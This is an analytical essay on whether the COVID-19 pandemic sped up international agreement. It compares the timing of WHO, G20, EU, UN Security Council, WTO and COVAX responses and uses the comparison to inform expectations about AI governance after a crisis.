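# COVID-19 as evidence on whether crises speed up international agreement

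## The claim that crises speed agreement, and how to time it

Chinese health officials first reported a cluster of infections with COVID-19, a respiratory disease, on 31 December 2019. Within months the disease had reached almost every country. In a March 2026 analysis, Chatham House, a London policy institute, put the official death toll at more than seven million and cited estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. Governments responded with emergency measures, a scheme for sharing vaccines, new health regulations and eventually a treaty. The dates of those efforts make the pandemic a good recent test of the old belief that crises speed up international agreement.

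The claim is that a shock shared by many countries makes their governments reach agreements that they would otherwise have reached later or never. The time between a crisis and a treaty can't prove or refute this by itself, because it has to be compared with how long agreement would have taken without the crisis. A treaty signed soon after a crisis may have been nearly finished when the crisis came, while one that took five years was quick if states normally need twenty to settle such a matter.

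Few people defend the claim without qualification. Researchers at Chatham House hold that crises don't guarantee progress but can make politically possible what was out of reach a month earlier. Their examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, after which states agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

The question matters for AI because many people who want international rules for it, and who think ordinary diplomacy has stalled, expect an AI emergency to push governments into agreement. If they are wrong, or right only about some kinds of agreement, waiting for an emergency is a poor plan and the work done beforehand matters more.

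### How a shock is supposed to produce an agreement

The standard account of why a shock should speed agreement comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon started from an earlier theory of how organisations make decisions, the "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the model as saying that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding often exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably. On this view, a remedy is quite often older than the problem it ends up solving, and governments do not follow a sequence of noticing a problem, searching for remedies and picking the best.

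Kingdon sorted all this activity into three "streams". The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the proposals that officials, academics and campaigners have worked out. The politics stream includes who governs, what organised interests want and what politicians take the public mood to be. Major change becomes possible when the three meet during a policy window, which is usually short. Someone also has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who spend their time and money attaching a favoured proposal to a new problem "policy entrepreneurs".

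Crises enter through the problem stream, as what Kingdon called focusing events. He used the term loosely for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the definition in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm on a place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

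In diplomacy, the chain from a crisis to an implemented agreement has several steps, and it can break at any of them. A shock convinces governments that they share a problem, and a workable proposal is available. Enough governments have a motive to accept it and the domestic support to do so, and someone presents the proposal as a solution to the problem before attention moves on. The governments then turn their decision into obligations and carry them out.

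Attention is the most reliable effect of a crisis, and COVID-19 drew it despite being an unusual focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) finds that the pandemic met only part of Birkland's definition of such an event. The disease was harmful and rare, but it spread over weeks, had no single location, and was known to American officials before the public. It still dominated the agenda. The paper models how outbreaks since 1995 affected mentions of emerging diseases in the US Congressional Record and the *New York Times*. It estimates that each increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases raised entries in the Record by almost 70 per cent and newspaper stories by more than 300 per cent. The estimates cover one country and only the first nine months of the pandemic, but SARS, Ebola and the influenza outbreaks in the same model had no comparable effect on the press.

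Governments can all pay attention to a crisis and still disagree about what the problem is. In a pandemic, one government may see the problem as slow reporting by the country where it began, while another sees it as rich states buying up the vaccines. DeLeo and colleagues point to school shootings in the United States, which dominate the agenda but seldom change the law, partly because rival camps use the moment to press their own versions of the problem. Chatham House finds a similar obstacle in the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed one another, and so never formed a lasting sense of common threat.

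A second weak point in the claim is the supply of proposals. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that someone may need to prepare solutions before policymakers become interested, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work through the options from scratch. They say most windows of opportunity close unused. Chatham House similarly observes that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones. If this is right, the claim needs to be qualified, because how fast governments can agree after a shock depends heavily on what they had drafted and built before it.

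Politics is harder to align between states than within one. Kingdon based his framework on interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy, and designed it to explain how issues get onto a government's agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe how later scholars extended it to decisions, implementation and international organisations. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that people use Kingdon's terms to mean different things. It is safest to treat the framework as a list of places where problems may arise. It does not predict how long anything will take. It was also designed around a single government, whereas a treaty with nearly two hundred potential parties needs something close to a policy window in many capitals at once.

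Windows also differ in length and in what governments do with them. In global health, some are scheduled. *Cervical cancer and the global health agenda* treats meetings of bodies such as the World Health Assembly as the moments when an issue can move. A long crisis may open several windows in succession, as DeLeo and colleagues suggest COVID-19 did. But they found that the US Congress used its first windows almost entirely for relief. Between March and August 2020 it enacted eleven laws on the pandemic, the first, worth $8.3 billion, two days after its introduction. None was designed to prevent the next pandemic. A legislature's speed in spending money on a visible emergency is weak evidence about how it will handle reform.

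A shock can also weaken cooperation between states. Oran Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, warned that crises may affect existing arrangements differently from new ones. In Young's example, northern fur seal numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, and the United States refused to ratify a protocol that would have extended the seal treaty regime. The common explanation was that many animal-rights advocates thought the existing rules were inadequate to the problem.

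### When to start the clock and when to stop it

In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) treat whether states agree, what they agree to and how long they take as separate things to explain. They measure duration from when an issue reaches the active international agenda to when states conclude an agreement. They remark that two decades or more is not uncommon, and Antarctica is one of their cases.

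That measure stops at a signed or adopted text. For the pandemic a finer division is more useful, because different efforts got stuck at different places:

- **Call:** a government or senior official publicly asks for an agreement.
- **Mandate:** a body with the authority to do so opens formal talks, usually with a deadline.
- **Negotiation:** states bargain over the text.
- **Adoption:** the negotiating states approve a final text, which does not yet bind them.
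- **Entry into force:** the agreement starts to bind the states that have accepted it.
- **Working implementation:** governments and agencies do what the text requires, so that money moves and laboratories send samples.

How long the Pandemic Agreement, the treaty that grew out of COVID-19, took depends mostly on which endpoint is used. The call for a treaty came after about a year. Adoption came on 20 May 2025, almost five years and four months after the WHO's formal alarm of late January 2020. Entry into force has no date, since states still cannot sign the treaty in December 2026. All three answers are correct, so someone could choose among them to show that crises speed agreement or that they do not. The starting point matters much less, because the first report of the disease, the formal alarm and the WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic in March 2020 all fall within about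 ten weeks.

The interval between adoption and entry into force is easy to overlook, and it can last years. According to the publishing history of WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), representatives of 61 states signed the document on 22 July 1946, and it entered into force on 7 April 1948, more than twenty months later. Amendments that the Assembly adopted in 1973, 1976, 1986 and 1998 took roughly four to eight years to come into force, and one that it adopted in 1965 has still not done so. No emergency prompted these amendments, some of which only enlarged a board, so they indicate how long acceptance takes without urgency.

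Timing an agreement to its entry into force also leaves open whether states will follow it. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for explicit written rules that states do not expect one another to follow, and give the many truce agreements in Bosnia as examples. Any measure of speed that stopped before implementation would count such an agreement as a success.

### Four kinds of outcome

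"Agreement" also covers instruments that require different things of a state. A declaration states a shared intention but creates no legal duty. A funding or purchasing scheme works through pledges and contracts, and involves only those who pay in or receive. Regulations with an opt-out rule bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline. A treaty that needs ratification binds only the states that ratify it, which in many countries requires parliament's approval.

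Most of the pandemic negotiations took place under the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency for health, and its Constitution provides for three of the four. The WHO's member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which can also hold a special session if a majority of members or the Executive Board asks for one. The Board, made up of 34 people designated by selected member states, may authorise the Director-General to take the steps needed to fight an epidemic. It can do this at once, but only within the organisation's existing functions and funds, and doing so creates no new duties for governments.

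The Assembly can create new duties by two routes. Under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution, it can adopt conventions or agreements on any matter within the organisation's competence by a two-thirds vote. Such a treaty comes into force for each member only when that member accepts it under its own constitutional procedures. Article 20 adds some pressure to accept, but no obligation. Every member must take action on acceptance within eighteen months of adoption, and one that does not accept must explain why.

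Article 21 lets the Assembly adopt regulations, and under Article 22 these come into force for all members after due notice, except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a regulation, whereas an Article 19 agreement binds only governments that accept it. This difference is large because many of the almost two hundred governments are busy or indifferent. But the quicker route is limited to the five subjects listed in Article 21, which include quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease, standards for diagnostic procedures, and the safety of pharmaceutical products in international commerce. Far-reaching duties about money or the supply of vaccines fit easily under Article 19, but it is debatable whether they would fit that list.

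Article 23 covers all non-binding measures by allowing the Assembly to make recommendations. No article specifically covers purchasing schemes, because they depend more on buyers and sellers than on legal authority.

| Outcome | What brings it into effect | Position of a state that does nothing | Example from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration or recommendation | A vote or joint statement | No legal duty | Resolutions of 2020 |
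| Funding or purchasing scheme | Pledges and contracts | Outside the scheme | COVAX, the pooled vaccine scheme |
| Regulations with an opt-out rule | Adoption, notice and the passing of a deadline | Bound | Amendments to the International Health Regulations |
| Treaty | Adoption, then acceptance by each state | Not bound | Pandemic Agreement |

A fair test of the claim has to compare agreements that require similar commitments. If a resolution took weeks and a treaty took years, the difference may be due only to how much more the treaty required, rather than to the crisis.

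### The rules in place in January 2020

When COVID-19 appeared, states already had one binding instrument for outbreaks, the International Health Regulations (IHR). The Assembly had adopted their predecessor under Article 21 in 1951 and thoroughly rewrote the rules in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak. By 2020 the IHR bound 196 states. Each had to build a basic capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and maintain an office to communicate with the WHO. The Director-General could declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the system's formal alarm, and issue accompanying recommendations. States could also add their own health measures within vague limits, and this freedom had long caused disputes.

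So the problem was no surprise, and the forum and the alarm both existed, but much else was missing. The PHEIC was the highest level of alarm, so there was no legal category for a pandemic as distinct from a serious regional outbreak. The Regulations had no compliance mechanism and no committee of states to oversee how governments carried them out. They did not deal with fair access to vaccines and other health products, or set up a way to coordinate finance for poorer countries. The WHO could not force a government to do anything. States also had no draft pandemic treaty to work from, so what Kingdon calls the policy stream held few developed proposals when the problem arrived.

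They had also been unwilling to amend their existing rules. Between 2005 and the pandemic, the Assembly amended the IHR once, in 2014, to make a technical change to how long a yellow fever vaccination remains valid. Member states and WHO officials feared that reopening the text would start a negotiation with an unpredictable outcome.

Even a willing Assembly could not have brought new rules into force quickly. Under the IHR as they stood in January 2020, states had eighteen months to reject an amendment, and it came into force twenty-four months after the Director-General notified them of it. If the Assembly had rewritten the Regulations at its regular session in May 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, the new rules could not have bound any government before the middle of 2022.

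## What was agreed quickly in 2020, and what was not

Because new health regulations could not take effect for two years, governments that wanted to act together in 2020 had to use powers they already had or make deals outside the WHO. Some of those deals took weeks, others took most of a year, and a few efforts failed. The natural starting point for timing them is 30 January 2020, when the WHO Director-General declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

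A fair comparison also depends on who had to consent, whether someone already had the authority to act, whether anyone had to give up scarce goods, and whether the result was binding.

### The alarm and the genome

The WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency without any government's consent, but first hears a committee of independent experts. A timeline by the WHO (2020) shows that the committee first met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. When it met again a week later, it recommended the declaration. By then, according to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations Emergency Committee* (2020), China had 7,711 confirmed cases and other countries had 83. The committee also wanted a level of alert short of an emergency, but only if the WHO could create it without "reopening negotiations on the text" of the IHR.

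Nearly three weeks earlier, scientists had published the virus's genome, which laboratories needed to design tests and vaccines. The WHO's committee praised China for sharing it quickly. But no governments had agreed to share it, and the Chinese authorities had tried to control its release. The Associated Press reported in *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) that one government laboratory had decoded the virus by 2 January and two more by 5 January. China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission.

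Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample on 3 January and had a complete genome less than forty hours later. He told the story in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*. He sent the sequence to a public American database on 5 January, but such databases can take days or weeks to process a submission. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, phoned Zhang to ask for permission to release it, and Zhang agreed during the call. Chinese state laboratories published their own sequences the next day.

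The exact date is in dispute. Holmes's online post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), is dated 10 January. GISAID, which runs a database of virus genomes, credits China's disease control agency with sharing the first sequences on it shortly after midnight UTC on 10 January (*Data availability*, 2023). The WHO's timeline gives 12 January as the date China shared the sequence. This difference of two days at most does not affect the comparison with other measures. People also disagree about the motive for the delay. Dale Fisher, a Singapore physician who joined a WHO mission to China, told TIME that it looked more like "appropriate verification" than malice.

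One research team could decide by itself to share the genome and would still have it afterwards. Sharing it had large effects. Scientists mapped about 20,000 genomes of the virus within three months, according to TIME, compared with about 1,600 in three years for the West African Ebola epidemic. This is good evidence that researchers can cooperate fast in an emergency, but weak evidence about whether governments can.

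### Central banks and creditors

Central banks were the first public authorities to reach a substantial agreement. A swap line lets a foreign central bank borrow dollars from the US Federal Reserve in exchange for its own currency, then lend them to domestic banks that need them. The Federal Reserve already had permanent lines with five other central banks. On 15 March (day 45), the six jointly cut the interest rate on these loans by a quarter of a percentage point and added 84-day loans to the existing one-week loans (Federal Reserve, *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity*, 2020). The changes took effect within days.

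On day 49 the Federal Reserve (2020) opened temporary swap lines with nine more central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Six could borrow up to $60 billion each and three up to $30 billion each, for a total of $450 billion. A day later the original six central banks announced that they would offer one-week loans daily instead of weekly (Federal Reserve, *Coordinated central bank action*, 2020).

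No parliament had to vote on any of this, and the lender could create the currency it was lending. It could also choose its partners. None of the fourteen central banks belonged to a low-income country, so the poorest states had to look elsewhere for help.

The main agreement for the poorest countries came on 15 April (day 76), when finance ministers of the G20 (2020), a group of large economies, agreed to suspend those countries' debt payments from 1 May (day 92). The governments that had lent the money had to consent. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, notes that the agreement came after China committed to act in line with the Paris Club, a group of mostly rich creditor countries.

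The terms help to explain why they agreed so fast. A borrower had to request the suspension, have or have requested IMF financing, and spend the money this freed on responding to the crisis. After a one-year grace period, it would repay the deferred amount over three years. The ministers specified that the suspension should be neutral in net present value, so creditor governments would be paid later without reducing the value of their claims. For example, a $100 payment deferred for *n* years at an interest rate *r* becomes 100(1 + *r*)ⁿ dollars, which is worth $100 today at the same discount rate.

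Ministers could only call on private lenders to join. The World Bank's *Debt Service Suspension Initiative* (2022) reports that one did, that 48 of the 73 eligible countries took part, and that $12.9 billion in payments was suspended by the end of 2021. A later report by BNN Bloomberg (2022) puts the amount suspended at $8.9 billion and adds that the same 48 countries still paid $99 billion in debt service during the suspension. According to a briefing by the campaign group Debt Justice, *How the G20 debt suspension initiative benefits private lenders* (2021), 46 applicant countries had 23 per cent of their external payments suspended up to June 2021, while private lenders suspended 0.2 per cent of the payments due to them.

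A G20 working group also discussed a new issue of special drawing rights, the reserve asset that the IMF can create for its members. This was more generous than the measure the G20 agreed quickly and would have cost creditors more, but a footnote to the April communiqué records that there was "no consensus" on it.

### Two agreements in the European Union

The EU's governments went further, because both of their main agreements required powers that the European Commission, the EU's executive, lacked when the pandemic began.

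The first concerned vaccines. EU emergency rules did not let the Commission buy supplies on members' behalf, and the existing procedure for joint purchases was too slow, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). Governments changed the rules in April 2020, before anyone had a plan to buy vaccines with them. In May, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands began jointly seeking doses for themselves, and on 13 June (day 135) AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million. Five days later the EU launched joint purchasing under an agreement with all 27 members, and its negotiators took over the four countries' deal on behalf of all of them.

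Compared with Britain and the United States, the EU was slow to start. Britain had set up its vaccine taskforce on day 78, about two months earlier, and the United States had announced its programme on day 106, about one month earlier. By November 2021 the Commission had nonetheless signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses. The members had pooled their claims to vaccines that did not yet exist, which is easier than giving up doses they already held. They had also become one very large buyer in a market with limited supply, which put COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines, and countries outside the EU at a disadvantage.

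The recovery fund was harder to agree because it involved large transfers between countries. France and Germany presented their plan on 18 May (day 109), and leaders later approved a fund of €750 billion, including €390 billion in grants, according to the German Federal Government's *EU recovery fund*. The Commission made its proposal on 27 May (day 118), and leaders reached agreement on 21 July (day 173) after four days of talks. They allowed the Commission to finance the recovery by borrowing on the markets, which the European Commission's *EU leaders agreed 1.82 trillion budget for the next seven years* (2020) calls a first in European history.

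That was a political deal, and making it law took much longer. The Council, where member governments vote, adopted the necessary decision on 14 December (day 319), and all 27 countries then had to approve it under their own constitutions. In late March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court told the president not to ratify, according to European Sources Online's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2020/2053 on the system of own resources*. This delayed ratification, but every member had ratified by the end of May, and the decision came into force on 1 June 2021 (day 488).

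The best evidence from 2020 that a crisis can speed up a binding agreement is the Own Resources Decision, which, unusually, has something close to a control case. *National ratification of the Own Resources Decision* (D'Alfonso, 2021) reports that members took five and a half months to ratify it, compared with two years and four months for its 2014 predecessor under the same procedure. Negotiations had also dragged on since the Commission's first proposal in May 2018, and gained momentum only when they became tied to the recovery plan two years later.

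It is less clear that the sense of emergency was the reason for the speed. As D'Alfonso explains, late ratification had caused little trouble before, because the old financing rules stayed in force and the new ones applied retroactively. In 2021 the Commission could not start borrowing for the fund until every member had ratified, so every government that expected money had a reason to hurry. The package also gave Germany, the Netherlands and three other countries annual reductions in their contributions. Few global negotiations can offer rewards on that scale.

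### The Security Council

The UN Security Council had the authority to act from the start and was asking governments for much less. On 23 March (day 53), UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could concentrate on the disease. In total, 171 UN members and observers endorsed a non-binding statement of support. According to the International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020), no Council member fundamentally opposed the idea. Yet the Council did not adopt Resolution 2532, which backed the ceasefire, until 1 July (day 153).

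Most of the delay came from a quarrel between the United States and China over wording. American diplomats at first insisted that the text refer to the "Wuhan virus". After President Trump suspended funding for the WHO in April, they refused to accept any mention of it. China wanted to keep out any criticism of its conduct, and saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO. In May the two countries' diplomats in New York were ready to accept an indirect reference to the WHO, but Washington rejected the compromise and discussion stopped until late June.

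The final text does not mention the WHO (UN News, 2020), but it cites a resolution recognising the organisation's role, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 2 April (day 63). All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for the final text (UN Security Council, 2020).

By then few ceasefires remained. Guterres had reported in early April that armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded well to the appeal, but many of them resumed fighting while the Council argued. Crisis Group judged a month after the vote that the resolution's practical effects had been "all but nil". Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited it in offering a truce, and the Colombian government turned the offer down. The Council "demands" an end to hostilities in the resolution but threatens no penalty, and lawyers can argue about which of its powers it was using. Crisis Group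 doubts that a quicker vote would have made the ceasefires last.

The delay looks worse when compared with the Council's response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In September 2014 the Council held its first emergency meeting on a declared PHEIC and unanimously adopted a resolution, sponsored by a record 130 states, that acknowledged the WHO's leading role. The two cases differ in more than size, since in 2014 the UN had peacekeepers in Liberia who could help with the response, and the United States and China were working together. But anyone who thinks that a bigger shock produces faster agreement has to explain why the Council acted more readily on a regional epidemic than on a pandemic.

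### Export bans, borders and patents

Any government can restrict trade or travel on its own, so agreement in these areas would have meant governments holding back from restrictions. The rules for doing so already existed. When the Director-General declared the PHEIC, the WHO advised against any travel or trade restriction, based on the information then available. The IHR required a state that significantly interfered with international traffic to send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours.

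Many governments closed their borders anyway. Welsh writes in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that high-income countries banned exports of key medical supplies early in the crisis, in defiance of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules favour open trade. Welsh also describes a continued lack of compliance with the IHR. In April the G20's finance ministers promised full compliance with the IHR and agreed that emergency trade measures must be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". In effect, they accepted that governments would take such measures and left each government to judge its own.

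Some of the border closures may have been good policy, since the WHO's advice was explicitly provisional. Even so, the episode supports Young's warning that a crisis can damage existing international arrangements. Masks and ventilators were scarce, and a government that kept exporting them would have had to justify the exports to its own hospitals.

The dispute over vaccine patents lasted longest. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend a range of intellectual property rules for products needed against COVID-19. The WTO could grant such a waiver, but it works by consensus, so a few members could block it. Welsh writes that high-income countries defended the rights of vaccine producers against the wishes of many poorer countries. Members reached a decision in June 2022, about twenty months after the proposal and roughly 870 days after the PHEIC declaration.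 By then the EU had fully vaccinated 80 per cent of its adults.

The decision was also much narrower than the proposal. It made it easier for developing countries to authorise production of patented vaccines, but left tests and treatments for later. It did not require companies to share their know-how. On this issue, a long crisis did not overcome the opposition of states with something valuable to lose, although it may have helped the other side get a partial concession.

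### How 75 international organisations responded

These cases are well known partly because they were dramatic, so a wider sample is useful. Debre and Dijkstra's *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (2021) scored how 75 major international organisations responded to the first wave of the pandemic, from March to June 2020. The scores were based on each organisation's website and ranged from 0, for no response, to 5, for new policy instruments in new areas of work. Twenty-two organisations did nothing or only issued statements, 35 carried on with their existing tasks and tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new instruments. The International Whaling Commission scored 0, the WTO scored 2 for a joint statement and some trade figures, and the EU scored 5.

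Debre and Dijkstra then used an ordered logit model, a form of regression for outcomes that fall into ranked steps, to find what predicted a higher score. Staff size was one of the strongest predictors. They say that an organisation with ten times as many staff had a 1.6 times higher probability of responding at all. But 1.6 matches the odds ratio implied by their coefficient of about 0.5, so the difference in probability is probably smaller. Organisations with a broad remit also did more than specialised ones, and there was weaker evidence that organisations whose members had more COVID-19 cases did more too.

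The overall authority that states had delegated to an organisation was not a significant predictor, and neither was the extent to which they decided jointly, for instance by majority vote. The power to set the policy agenda was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Having both the United States and China as members made no significant difference, which seems hard to reconcile with what happened in the Security Council.

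The study probably measures mostly what permanent staff did. Debre and Dijkstra point out that many governing bodies were not meeting in those months, so the two powers may have had no opportunity to block anything. They also concede that joint membership is a crude measure of rivalry. Large organisations may look better on their websites because they have more people to write them. The scores record whether an organisation tried something new, not whether it worked or whether states accepted a new obligation.

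With those limits, the study fits the individual cases fairly well. Organisations that could act without a fresh decision by all their members often did so, and most used the tools they had. But existing authority did not guarantee quick agreement, since the Security Council and the WTO both had it and were still slow. Scarcity does not explain every delay either, because Resolution 2532 was held up even though its opponents had almost nothing to give up. The recovery fund is the main exception among the quick agreements, because governments created new powers and moved substantial sums, but they were 27 neighbours with shared institutions and a large payment waiting for them. None of the agreements reached in 2020 placed a lasting new legal duty on states worldwide.

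| Measure | Days after the PHEIC | Who had to consent | Did authority already exist? | Did anyone give up scarce goods? | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the genome | 18 to 20 days before | One research team | Chinese authorities had forbidden publication | No | No |
| Central-bank swap lines | 45 to 50 | The central banks involved | Yes | No | Yes, between the banks |
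| G20 debt suspension | 76 (agreed), 92 (started) | Creditor governments | Yes, over their own loans | They deferred payments | A political commitment, carried out through bilateral agreements |
| EU joint vaccine purchasing | 140 | 27 member states | Only from April 2020 | They pooled claims to future doses | Yes |
| EU recovery fund | 173 (political deal), 319 (adopted), 488 (in force) | 27 member states, each by ratification | No | Yes, money | Yes |
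| Security Council Resolution 2532 | 153 | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Yes | No | Debatable, with no penalty |
| Restraint on export bans and border closures | Never achieved | Every government | Yes, but without enforcement | It would have required sharing medical supplies | The existing rules were; the WHO's advice was not |
| WTO decision on vaccine patents | About 870 | In practice, all WTO members | Yes | Some exclusive rights | It gave permission and imposed no duty to share |

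## COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines

COVAX, the main effort to share COVID-19 vaccines worldwide, pooled money to buy doses and divide them among countries. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a bold attempt to avoid what happened in the H1N1 influenza pandemic, when rich countries donated their surplus vaccine late.

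### The design on paper

Three organisations launched COVAX at the end of April 2020, about three months after the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) paid for vaccine development, and the WHO set the rules for allocating doses. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, managed the money and negotiated with manufacturers. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, organised much of the buying and shipping and became a formal partner in 2021.

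Ninety-two lower-income economies were eligible for donor-funded doses through the Advance Market Commitment, a fund that Gavi launched in June 2020, before any regulator had licensed a vaccine. All other countries that joined COVAX had to pay for their own doses.

Gavi's *COVAX Facility Explainer* sets out the terms for these self-financing countries. Each chose what share of its population to cover, between 10 and 50 per cent, and picked one of two contracts. Under a committed purchase, a country promised to buy whichever approved vaccines COVAX allocated to it, and could refuse only those costing more than $21.10 a dose, twice the estimated average of $10.55. Under an optional purchase, it could refuse any vaccine, either before Gavi signed with the manufacturer or later, when Gavi confirmed the order.

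Countries that kept the option not to buy had to pay more in advance. Gavi expected to need $6.2 billion to get started, mostly for down payments to manufacturers and for expanding production. That was $3.10 for each of 2 billion doses, and an optional purchaser paid all of it upfront. A committed purchaser paid $1.60 a dose upfront and guaranteed the remaining $8.95 of the estimated cost, and Gavi could borrow against that guarantee. Gavi gives the example of a country of 70 million people that wants two doses each for 30 per cent of them, or 42 million doses. At these rates, the country would pay $130.2 million upfront as an optional purchaser and $67.2 million as a committed one.

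| | Committed purchase | Optional purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment per dose | $1.60 | $3.10 |
| Guarantee per dose | $8.95 | $0.40 |
| Upfront payment for 42 million doses | $67.2 million | $130.2 million |
| Guarantee for 42 million doses | $375.9 million | $16.8 million |
| Right to refuse a vaccine | Only on price | Yes |

COVAX was a form of insurance for rich countries. If the vaccines they had backed failed, they could still buy others through the pool. In return, their orders would make COVAX a large enough customer to get good terms for everyone. According to Cooper and colleagues, the British government pushed to include self-financing countries and to offer them the optional contract, which many people considered unfair because it favoured the richest.

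Under the WHO's allocation rule, COVAX would in principle offer every participant enough vaccine for 20 per cent of its population, to protect the most vulnerable, before any participant could receive more. Until then, it would distribute doses in proportion to population. Gavi's imaginary country would get its first 28 million doses this way, but would have to wait for the other 14 million until COVAX had offered every participant enough for 20 per cent.

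COVAX's rule for allocating doses counted only those supplied by COVAX, so a country that had already vaccinated half its people through its own contracts had the same claim on the next shipment as one that had vaccinated nobody.

### From launch to closure

COVAX eventually had 193 participants. Self-financing countries had to pay by 9 October 2020, 253 days after the PHEIC declaration. This was a quick start for a scheme of its size. Governments signed contracts with an existing organisation, so they did not need a treaty.

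COVAX's target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. About 950 million were for donor-funded countries and another 950 million for self-financing ones, with 50 million set aside for refugees and others whom government programmes might miss.

Early deliveries were encouraging. India received some doses in January 2021, and the first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February (day 391). Six weeks later COVAX had sent 38 million doses to 100 countries. Rich countries had started vaccinating only in December 2020, and poorer countries had typically waited years longer than rich ones for new vaccines.

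Deliveries then fell behind, and by the end of 2021 COVAX had distributed 957 million doses, less than half its target. Donor-funded countries received 833 million, fairly close to their target of 950 million, but most of those doses arrived in the last months of the year. Self-financing countries received about 110 million, and the humanitarian reserve delivered 3.2 million.

Forecasts made during the year were also too hopeful. In June 2021 Gavi expected to have delivered 1.8 billion doses to donor-funded countries by the first quarter of 2022, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation* (2021). Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023) shows that deliveries to these countries stood at 1.76 billion doses in October 2023.

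By the time COVAX closed on 31 December 2023, it had delivered 1.98 billion doses to 146 countries, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). That was roughly the number originally planned, but two years late. The doses made up almost 13 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccines distributed worldwide and 74 per cent of those that reached low-income countries.

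### Why rich countries bought their own

An invented example shows why a government might buy vaccines for itself even if it would be better off when everyone pools. Suppose two rich states each choose between buying through the pool and buying directly. If they get their vaccines at the same time, the vaccines are worth $6 billion to each state. If only one buys directly, it moves ahead in the queue, so its vaccines are worth $9 billion and the other state's only $3 billion. If both buy directly, neither gets ahead, and each state's vaccines are again worth $6 billion.

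Each state that stays in the pool also makes it a stronger buyer, which lets poorer countries vaccinate sooner. Trade then recovers faster and fewer new variants emerge. Suppose each rich state gains 2 from this for every rich state in the pool. The table shows the total benefit to one rich state.

| | The other state pools | The other state buys directly |
|---|---|---|
| This state pools | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
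| This state buys directly | 9 + 2 = 11 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

A state that leaves the pool gains 3 from its better place in the queue and loses 2 from the slower recovery abroad, so buying directly is worth 1 more whatever the other state does. Leaving also lowers the other state's payoff by 5, but the state that leaves doesn't take this into account. Both states therefore buy directly and get 6 each, instead of the 10 each they would get by pooling, and poorer countries lose as well.

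COVAX did little to change this choice, because countries could join the pool and still sign their own contracts. A rich country could use COVAX as insurance while keeping its early access to doses.

Welsh questions an assumption behind the example, that rich states gain much from vaccination elsewhere. High-income countries could take steps to protect themselves whatever poorer countries did, and not everyone accepts the slogan that "no one is safe until everyone is safe". If the shared benefit falls from 2 to 0, the two rich states get 6 each whether both pool or both buy directly. If pooling also delays their own doses, it leaves them worse off.

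Rich countries' actions in 2020 are consistent with either version, but the remedies differ. If rich countries would all gain from pooling, an enforceable promise not to buy outside the pool would help, and they would have reason to sign it. If Welsh is right, the dispute is about who gets the doses, and rich countries would want something in return for signing.

### What went wrong

Donors promised money quickly but were slow to send it. By December 2020 they had pledged $2.4 billion to the fund for lower-income countries, but Gavi had received only $400 million. Many donor governments needed parliamentary approval before they could pay. Gavi's rules required it to have the resources to back any binding order, and its audit and finance committee at first stopped it from using its core funds to fill the gap. It therefore signed only non-binding agreements with some manufacturers.

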